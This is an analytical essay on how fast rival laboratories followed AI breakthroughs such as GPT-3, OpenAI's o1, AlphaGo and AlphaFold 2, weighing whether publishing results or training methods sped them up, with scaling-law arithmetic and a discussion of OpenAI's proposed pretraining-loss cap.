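For the top row, Cottier drew trend lines through Epoch AI's records of earlier models and read off when each would reach GPT-3's compute. His five lines gave results from 9 to 75 months, depending on which models he included and how he grouped them, and he averaged those too. He thought the average was too late, because experts would have been watching the most expensive systems, not typical ones. To correct for this in the middle row, he calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since language models with ten times as much compute as the trend predicted were common. The result was late July 2020. He weighted this estimate most heavily because it was closest to what he wanted to know.

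The average is therefore fragile. Two of the three estimates lie outside his overall interval, which he said should probably be wider. Leaving out only the 75-month line would reduce the 11 months to about nine. By the estimate he considered most relevant, GPT-3 was barely early.

Another reason for the surprise is that OpenAI, in Cottier's view, was willing to spend more on compute than its competitors. Turc told him that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, but that it might not have been a priority.

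### From eleven months to six

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months (range 1 to 18). He started from a figure of 11 months and adjusted it by judgement. He lowered it because Turc hadn't found GPT-3 very surprising and because interest in such models had been growing since 2018. He widened the range because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

The six-month figure therefore doesn't independently confirm the first measurement. Cottier also used it as his estimate of how long somebody else would have taken to discover a model like GPT-3, or the regularities behind it, if OpenAI had published nothing. All three numbers belong to one chain of reasoning, so they aren't separate findings.

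Even so, the six-month figure is useful to compare with EleutherAI's. If knowing that GPT-3 worked brought the strongest competitors forward by six months, that is a large effect in a fast-moving field. It is still much less than the two years the public went without an equivalent model because OpenAI withheld the weights.

### A dull paper and a popular product

OpenAI's researchers had tried not to draw attention to GPT-3. One staff member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the team delayed the paper for some months and then released "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The paper discussed GPT-3's weaknesses and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing. OpenAI didn't publish its usual blog post for a major result.

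The staff who wrote the GPT-3 paper did not want people to notice the model, and at first few did. On Google Trends, interest in GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of its later peak from the end of May until 11 July, then jumped to 36% and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found the same pattern, with mentions rising from almost none to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets came from early users of the commercial interface, who were showing that GPT-3 could write working software. The staff who sold the product needed this attention.

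Cottier ranked the factors that sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models and put publicity about what GPT-3 could do first, ahead of free or subsidised compute and open software tools. The examples tweeted in July taught specialists almost nothing about method that they couldn't have read in the May paper, so the ranking seems to support the demonstration effect, though more clearly for hobbyists and funders than for large laboratories. Hobbyists and funders plausibly needed to see the model work, and it fits that EleutherAI was founded in July rather than May. Large laboratories employed people to read such papers, and Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement strongly influenced their decisions.

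### What DeepMind already knew

DeepMind provides the best evidence that GPT-3 merely sped up work already under way. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, more than half a year before the GPT-3 paper. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" but didn't specify whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or something people had heard earlier.

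Cottier argued that DeepMind got ahead of Google because it had already noticed how much scaling could do. It therefore grasped the significance of GPT-3 at once, while Google took longer. DeepMind's head start could just as easily explain its lead. The laboratory that followed fastest had already started its own work, as one would expect if the news of GPT-3 contributed little.

News may also have travelled before publication. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, so people inside OpenAI would have known the result about seven months before the public did. He suspected that information sometimes passes between colleagues at different laboratories, and two people at leading laboratories informally agreed. The possibility of such leaks is one reason he couldn't say what caused the six-month speedup.

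He was more confident that nobody else had been about to publish the same thing. Nobody announced a comparable model until HyperCLOVA in May 2021, a year after the paper, which he thought was more than enough time to build one from scratch. The lack of announcements is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind kept Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, secret throughout 2021. Cameron had worried during the months of delay that another laboratory would publish first. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind also depends on how it is measured. It was about 18 months between papers and about 14 months between the ends of the training runs, but DeepMind finished its model only seven months after OpenAI's paper.

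### How quickly others follow now

Laboratories now catch up much faster than they did with GPT-3. Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing the best models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on an index that combines many tests, and for the period from January 2026 it found four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can train on public questions, knowingly or not. In hacking skills, the UK's AI Safety Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven as of October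 2026.

These figures are all far below the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. They show how long followers take but not why, and none is an attempt, like Cottier's, to estimate how much sooner a follower moved because it had heard the news.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to addressing the cause. It considers "four minute mile" effects, named after the story that runners found it easier to run a mile in under four minutes once one of them had done it. The main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories released their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

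Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that this can close a tenfold gap in compute. Even a laboratory that knew at once how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Two of the followers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn most of what they needed from a competitor's success, they could skip many of those experiments.

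Followers can now also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation that played little part in the race after GPT-3. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs severalfold. A quick follower in 2026 may have read how others got a result and copied some of the ability from their product, as well as knowing that the result was possible, so its speed is a poor measure of how much that knowledge alone helped.

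## Does it matter whether a laboratory publishes that scaling works or how to scale?

Rivals learned from the GPT-3 paper both that a much larger language model was worth having and roughly how OpenAI had built one, so it is hard to say which lesson mattered more. The two are easier to separate in later research on scaling, because laboratories have sometimes published only a curve showing that more compute improves a model, and sometimes published the recipe as well.

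### What a scaling law says

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual way to score a model's predictions. The score for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the score is 0.69, and if it gave it a 90% chance, the score is 0.11. The loss is the average score over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

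In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that loss on unseen text fell along a smooth curve as compute, data or the number of parameters grew, provided the other two weren't holding the model back. For compute, the curve was:

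L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

A scaling curve is a demonstration over the range the researchers tried and a forecast beyond it. Investors care about the forecast because it estimates how much the next tenfold increase in scale should improve results. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a blog post from a start-up that makes coding agents, includes charts with a solid line through the company's own training runs and a dashed line continuing past the largest. Magic uses the same kind of curve to estimate that its best model, which cost about $4 million to train, would have cost over $100 million using the recipe of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

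An investor can't tell from the curve what a lower loss will be worth. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on a more recent chart of this kind: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". GPT-3 gave part of the answer in 2020 by showing what one particular drop in loss had made possible. In the simple model, the scaling law had raised p, and GPT-3 then raised V.

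### The same compute, spent better

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, so it used about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. They recommended putting most of any increase into model size, so a laboratory with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

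In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a poor way to spend the money. From more than 400 training runs they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

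L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and however much text it was trained on. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text.

With 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². GPT-3's compute would therefore pay for about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The formula also gives the cost of matching GPT-3 under the new rule:

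| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.96 |
| Same loss, 20 tokens per parameter | 32 billion | 640 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.00 |

On these figures, a laboratory could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the compute. If Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the final training run is right, the better recipe would have saved about $7 million. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in 2024, and their constants give a smaller saving of about a third of the compute.

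DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat the company's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute. Other laboratories quickly applied the lesson. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models trained on far more text per parameter than GPT-3. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a quarter of the training compute, though better data and design also helped.

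Kaplan and colleagues showed that more compute lowers loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to use that compute. For a laboratory that had already decided to scale up, the second result was as useful as having between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much compute, but, as in the simple model, it was of no use to a laboratory that doubted scaling would work.

### What "how" consists of

The arithmetic above applies only if a laboratory can train the model. A model of GPT-3's size doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers need software that splits the work across hundreds or thousands of them. Much of that software was free. Megatron-LM, which Nvidia released in 2019, divides the calculations inside each layer among several chips. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft released in early 2020, spreads across the chips both the weights and the running totals that training keeps for each weight, so that no chip has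 to hold a full copy.

EleutherAI built the code for its 20-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, two software libraries for training large models. BigScience, an international research collaboration, combined them to train BLOOM, a model of about GPT-3's size that it released in 2022. Meta used Megatron-LM's method of splitting layers across processors to train OPT-175B. Groups trying to match GPT-3 could therefore start from tools that other companies had released for free.

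Training also has to stay stable. Meta's engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in about two months, largely because machines failed. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. Magic says its early attempts also "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways." Before it could improve anything, it needed several things, including reliable infrastructure and correct rules for changing the settings as models grow, and it says the most important job was hunting for bugs. Its later gains came from tens of separate changes, and many ideas that helped tiny models did nothing for large ones.

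Cottier guessed that by publishing all of GPT-3's settings, OpenAI saved a follower about 8% of the compute needed to copy the model, with a range of 1% to 20%, and saved EleutherAI about two weeks. He estimated that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. Having to assemble its own data delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks, by his estimate. These are one person's estimates, but it is plausible that the code would have helped EleutherAI more than Meta, because a large company already has engineers who can write it.

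The figure of four weeks may understate how much data matters to the quality of the result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of one year's public recipe and another year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, so the proportions may differ at full scale. A laboratory that published its model design and training settings but kept its data private would still be withholding much of the "how".

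### o1 and R1

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it showed that a new way of scaling worked without explaining how to do it. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, and with more time to reason before replying. Two plots showed its accuracy on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, rising with the compute used for training and for reasoning. These were in effect new scaling curves, but OpenAI put no amounts on the compute axes. On average, GPT-4o, its earlier model, solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

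OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Followers therefore had feasibility knowledge and a good deal of direction knowledge, since they knew that the gains came from reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. They didn't know how to reward the model. Many outsiders suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do, or that a second model graded each step.

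DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and on 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper. In the paper, Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, and wrote that how to do this effectively was still an open question. They had tried tree search and step-by-step grading, and reported that neither worked well at scale.

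Their successful method was simpler. They gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for showing its work in a set format. The model's score on the AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Much of this came from DeepSeek's own earlier work. The learning algorithm came from its mathematics model of February 2024, seven months before o1, and the starting point was its own large language model. DeepSeek's position resembled DeepMind's when GPT-3 came out. In the same week as R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 that it had also trained without tree search or step-by-step grading. Two teams arrived at such similar recipes within about four months of o1, which suggests that keeping the method secret gave OpenAI little protection against laboratories of that standard.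 We would also see this if both teams had been working on the idea before September.

In the version that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek added that the reinforcement learning cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying language model. It denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but said the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some help from a competitor's product can't be ruled out.

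Once DeepSeek had published its method, far weaker groups could follow. Within days, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the central effect for less than $30 in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had left out, mainly the training data and code.

These were much smaller achievements than R1, so the days they took can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's four months. But they do show who gains from each kind of disclosure. OpenAI's announcement was useful to a handful of laboratories that could already train a large model, while graduate students could use DeepSeek's paper.

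### A loss curve without the recipe

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of scaling record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

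The record covers 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, all of which predicted the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.99 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 corresponds to 2.2 tokens.

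METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is surprising because, under a scaling law, the loss would fall by slightly less each year if a laboratory kept one recipe and its compute grew at a steady rate. OpenAI must therefore have improved its recipe or increased its compute unusually fast, or both.

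A rival would most like to know which, but it can't tell from the chart because the horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training compute instead. A rival also can't place itself on the chart, because the test uses OpenAI's private code. Even a shared test would need adjusting. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look better than they are. Magic avoids this problem by measuring loss per byte of text.

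Rivals could learn that pretraining was producing large improvements again. The record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz took the small difference between the earlier models to mean that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports, for example, that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A laboratory that had given up on pretraining as exhausted would now have a reason to reconsider it.

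Pachocki also linked losses to abilities, which the 2020 scaling law couldn't do. 虎嗅's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year before they began solving them one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but didn't know what they would be.

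Those numbers make it possible to forecast from the record. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, puts an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732. If METR's recent rate held, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the rate before 2026, reaching those levels would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. A competitor that expects the recent rate to hold has a much stronger reason to hurry, though nothing in the record would help it train a better model.

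How much of this was news is disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained most of the bend. People who followed the industry knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used the compute it had accumulated. The commenter didn't claim to know that this was true, but called it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faulted METR for leaving it out. If this explanation is right, well-informed rivals learned little about OpenAI beyond exact figures.

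Most of the other criticism has been about loss as a measure, though several critics were grateful for the data. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits the hidden sample is small. Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. According to Lorica's summary, a cap on loss would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train.

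### Where the line should run

Pachocki's release implies a division in which laboratories publish how well their models predict but keep their methods to themselves. He also wants them to agree on a level of loss that none will go below until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The case for publishing the measurements is that nobody can agree on a limit, or check it, without a number that everyone can see. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other laboratories to publish theirs, and said it was fine if the numbers couldn't yet be compared between companies.

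In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported a cap on pre-training perplexity but thought the danger lay in methods. Under a cap, laboratories would keep finding better training techniques without using them in larger models. These could leak or be stolen, or a company could break the agreement and apply them all at once. They therefore favored limiting research on pretraining methods too. They also noted that loss is easy to manipulate. For example, a capable model that never used the letter "Z" would have infinite loss on ordinary text.

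Another argument for keeping methods private is that publishing them makes AI harder to govern. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that governments can control AI through compute because the most capable models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms weaken that control, and Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months. Publishing a training recipe like Hoffmann and colleagues' reduces the compute every reader needs, while publishing a scaling curve does not.

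Cottier came to a similar view from his case studies. He thought that changing what leading developers publish about their newest methods was more important than stopping others from releasing the weights of models more than a year old. He suspected that companies publish details of their methods because these make a result credible and help to attract researchers, who want their work to be reproducible. A laboratory that stops publishing them may lose staff to one that continues.

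Some organisations have gone further and tried to keep quiet about results as well as methods. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, decided to keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. In 2022 Conjecture, a safety company, announced that it would class each project as secret, private or public. Its co-founder, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, believes that the news of GPT-3 did nearly all the damage. The policy fits that belief, because classing a whole project as secret also hides whether it worked. Such secrecy also hides mistakes from outsiders, and Ord could question OpenAI's curve only because OpenAI had published it.

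## How quickly did others follow AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2?

Outsiders can't easily tell what a language-model laboratory knew about its rivals at any moment, because staff at different laboratories talk to each other and followers can query a competitor's product. The record is clearer for two other DeepMind projects, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each succeeded in a public contest, and the groups that followed published what they had built and, in most cases, how much compute it took.

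### AlphaGo's paper came before its famous match

Go has roughly 10^170 legal positions, too many for the brute-force calculation that had worked in chess. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), programs that judged a position by playing it out at random many times had reached amateur level and then stalled. In 2012 Zen, one of the strongest, beat a veteran Japanese professional who gave it a four-stone head start, and in March 2016 it beat another who gave it three stones. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) recall in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that experts thought a program able to beat a top professional was at least a decade away.

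AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind kept this quiet until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published a paper describing the method. DeepMind had trained neural networks on 30 million positions from human expert games, improved them by making the program play itself, and used them to choose which lines of play to explore and to evaluate positions. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

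| Date | Event | What outsiders gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | Nothing |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo paper | Result and method, but no code or weights |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Proof of greater strength |
| End of 2016 | Tencent's Fine Art reaches professional strength | A second strong program, also closed |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero paper | A simpler method that needs no human games |
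| Late 2017 | Leela Zero begins | Code, then weights as volunteers train them |
| May 2018 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo and Tencent's PhoenixGo | Code and weights |
| February 2019 | KataGo paper | A much cheaper method, with code and weights |

AlphaGo's methods were already public when it played Lee Sedol, so the case can't separate the effect of knowing that something can be done from the effect of knowing how. The match brought enormous publicity and added evidence of AlphaGo's strength, much as tweets did for GPT-3 in July 2020.

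The Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly started work on its Go program, Fine Art, in early 2016, around the time of AlphaGo's two victories. Fine Art played at a professional level about 11 months after the AlphaGo paper came out. In March 2017 it won a leading computer Go tournament that Zen had won the year before. AlphaGo seems to have prompted Tencent to enter computer Go, but it is unclear whether the paper or the match was responsible.

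Others were working on Go programs before the public knew about AlphaGo. Facebook described Darkforest, which predicted moves with a neural network, in November 2015, and the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had been writing Go software since at least 2008. Pascutto added deep learning to his program Leela in February 2017, but it finished only eighth in a tournament that August. He had read the same paper as Tencent's engineers but had far less hardware.

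### Matching AlphaGo Zero for a fiftieth of the compute

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi as AlphaZero. DeepMind did not release code or weights for either system, so followers had to write their own programs and pay for their own training.

Facebook released its Go program, ELF OpenGo, about six and a half months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that it beat professional players. According to Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), DeepMind trained AlphaZero at Go on 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for several days, or about 41 TPU-years (the work one TPU would do in 41 years). Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs, the more common kind of AI chip, for about two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years.

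Pascutto couldn't spend on that scale. Within weeks of the paper he published the code for a new program, Leela Zero, and asked volunteers to donate computing time. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the code came without trained weights, and part of the project was a community effort to produce them, which took years.

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs. In 19 days it surpassed ELF OpenGo, using about 1.4 GPU-years, a fiftieth of what Facebook had used to train it. By a comparison Wu calls conservative, KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

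Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. A program that learns from self-play ordinarily gets only the result of each game. Wu had KataGo play most moves quickly, so that it finished more games, and trained it to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end. These predictions made it possible to locate far more precisely where a lost game had gone wrong. Some of Wu's improvements relied on knowledge of Go that AlphaZero had not used, so the fiftyfold saving didn't come entirely from better general learning methods.

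Wu also borrowed from other followers. KataGo began with a small network and moved to larger ones, as Leela Zero had. It also learned to predict the opponent's next reply, an idea from Darkforest. Such borrowing depends on published methods. By the time Wu revised the paper in 2020, several people had used the KataGo code to train a program to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU.

KataGo's supporters continued training it after Wu's first run. By 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its newest networks had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, or about 41 GPU-years. That was nearly 30 times as much as Wu's first run, and it made KataGo the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

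### A result without a paper

AlphaFold 2 came out in the opposite order. It was tested in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that biologists have held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organisers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors score the predictions from 0 to 100. According to Bouatta and colleagues, a score of about 70 means the overall shape is correct, and about 90 means the atomic detail is correct.

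DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in the summer of 2020, and the organisers announced the results on 30 November. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference, but published no paper, code or weights until 15 July 2021.

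| Date | Event | What outsiders gained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2020 | CASP14 results | AlphaFold 2's scores, and an outline of its method from DeepMind's talk |
| 15 May 2021 | RoseTTAFold joins a continuous blind test | Its scores |
| 15 June 2021 | RoseTTAFold preprint | A method that came close to AlphaFold 2 |
| 15 July 2021 | Papers on both systems | Full methods, prediction code and weights |
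| Summer 2022 | HelixFold and Uni-Fold | Versions of AlphaFold 2 that others could retrain |
| November 2022 | OpenFold preprint | The same, with open training data |
| 8 May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 paper | Method in outline code, and a restricted web server |
| August–September 2024 | HelixFold3 and Chai-1 | Working code and weights for similar systems |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code | Code, with weights for academics on request |
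| 17 November 2024 | Boltz-1 | Code, weights and the means of retraining |

### What David Baker's group had heard

David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second at CASP14. Its RoseTTAFold paper, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, lists five advances that DeepMind had described at the conference:

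- It started from the raw sequences of related proteins, lined up side by side, instead of from statistics summarising them.
- It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of its input, in place of methods designed for images.
- It kept one track for sequences and another for the distances between amino acids, and passed information back and forth between them.
- It refined the positions of atoms in space directly, with a network whose answer turns with the protein when the protein is rotated.
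- It trained everything together, so that errors in the final shape adjusted every part of the network.

This is a good deal of direction knowledge, but Baek and colleagues still had to find a combination that worked. Without a published method, they tried many ways of passing information between the parts of the network. A network with two tracks did considerably better than trRosetta, the system behind their own CASP14 entries. They then added a third track for positions in space, which exchanged information with the other two throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2 worked out positions only after its other two tracks had finished. The three-track version was the best they tested.

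On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold clearly beat every entry except AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that limited hardware, differences in design or a lighter use of the network might explain why it was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. From 15 May to 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold outscored all the other automatic servers in a continuous blind test on 69 medium and hard proteins. The blind test matters because Baek's team already knew the CASP14 structures while developing the system.

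The group was short of compute. Its chips lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole, so it trained the network on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. The article gives the compute needed for a prediction but not for training. In *RoseTTAFold accurate protein structure prediction accessible to all* (2021), the Institute for Protein Design, which Baker heads, promised a structure in as little as ten minutes on a gaming computer. Baek and colleagues add that the ten minutes apply to proteins of fewer than 400 amino acids and follow about an hour and a half of searching databases.

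DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. By July 2021, Jumper and colleagues had found that they could drop one computationally heavy step with almost no loss of accuracy, and a single GPU then took about a minute to run one model on a protein of 384 amino acids. The original demonstration had therefore overstated the computing power needed, and anyone who relied on it might have concluded that university laboratories couldn't compete.

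### Why this is the cleanest case

Baker's group competed just before the announcement of AlphaFold 2 and again within months of it, so we can compare the same team's work before and after. Assessors had scored the group's earlier method and AlphaFold 2 on the same unseen proteins, so there was little doubt that the result was real. Nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2, so the group couldn't train its new model, RoseTTAFold, on AlphaFold 2's predictions, as developers trying to match a leading language model can now train on its outputs. As far as anyone knows, there was also no espionage, and no long-delayed paper circulated privately. The RoseTTAFold preprint appeared six and a half months after the announcement.

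Even here, Baker's group learned more than that high accuracy was possible. Within days, it also knew which five ideas DeepMind had used. In the simple model, the scores would have justified starting the search and the list of ideas would have shortened it. The case separates fairly well the effect of knowing the general approach from that of knowing the detailed method. An expert team with an outline came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about half a year, and the missing details plausibly account for some of the remaining gap.

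Baker's group and Facebook each took about six and a half months, but they were doing different things. Facebook had a full paper, reproduced its method and reached superhuman strength at Go with 74 GPU-years of compute, while Baker's group designed its own system on modest hardware and fell short of AlphaFold 2.

### What the code added

DeepMind's July 2021 release of AlphaFold 2 included everything needed to make predictions. Other researchers built it into their own programs, including some that predict how proteins fit together. According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, ColabFold, a modified version of the released code, needed less compute with minimal loss of accuracy. It let people predict structures for proteins of up to 1,000 amino acids on Google's free online service.

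The AlphaFold 2 release left out the training code and the costly training data. According to *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024), this made it hard to adapt the model to new tasks. Retraining it on protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, produced the best system for predicting them, but until recently only DeepMind could retrain it.

OpenFold rebuilt the parts of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had not released. Its developers posted a preprint in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's paper. By then, teams at the Chinese companies Baidu and DP Technology had published their own trainable versions. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt training data, reports average scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein parts from the 2022 CASP structure prediction contest, a difference well within the margin of error.

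A full training run took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or roughly seven weeks on the 44 GPUs the team used. The model reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of that time. Training one AlphaFold 2 model took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, but DeepMind trained several, and the figure excludes all earlier experiments.

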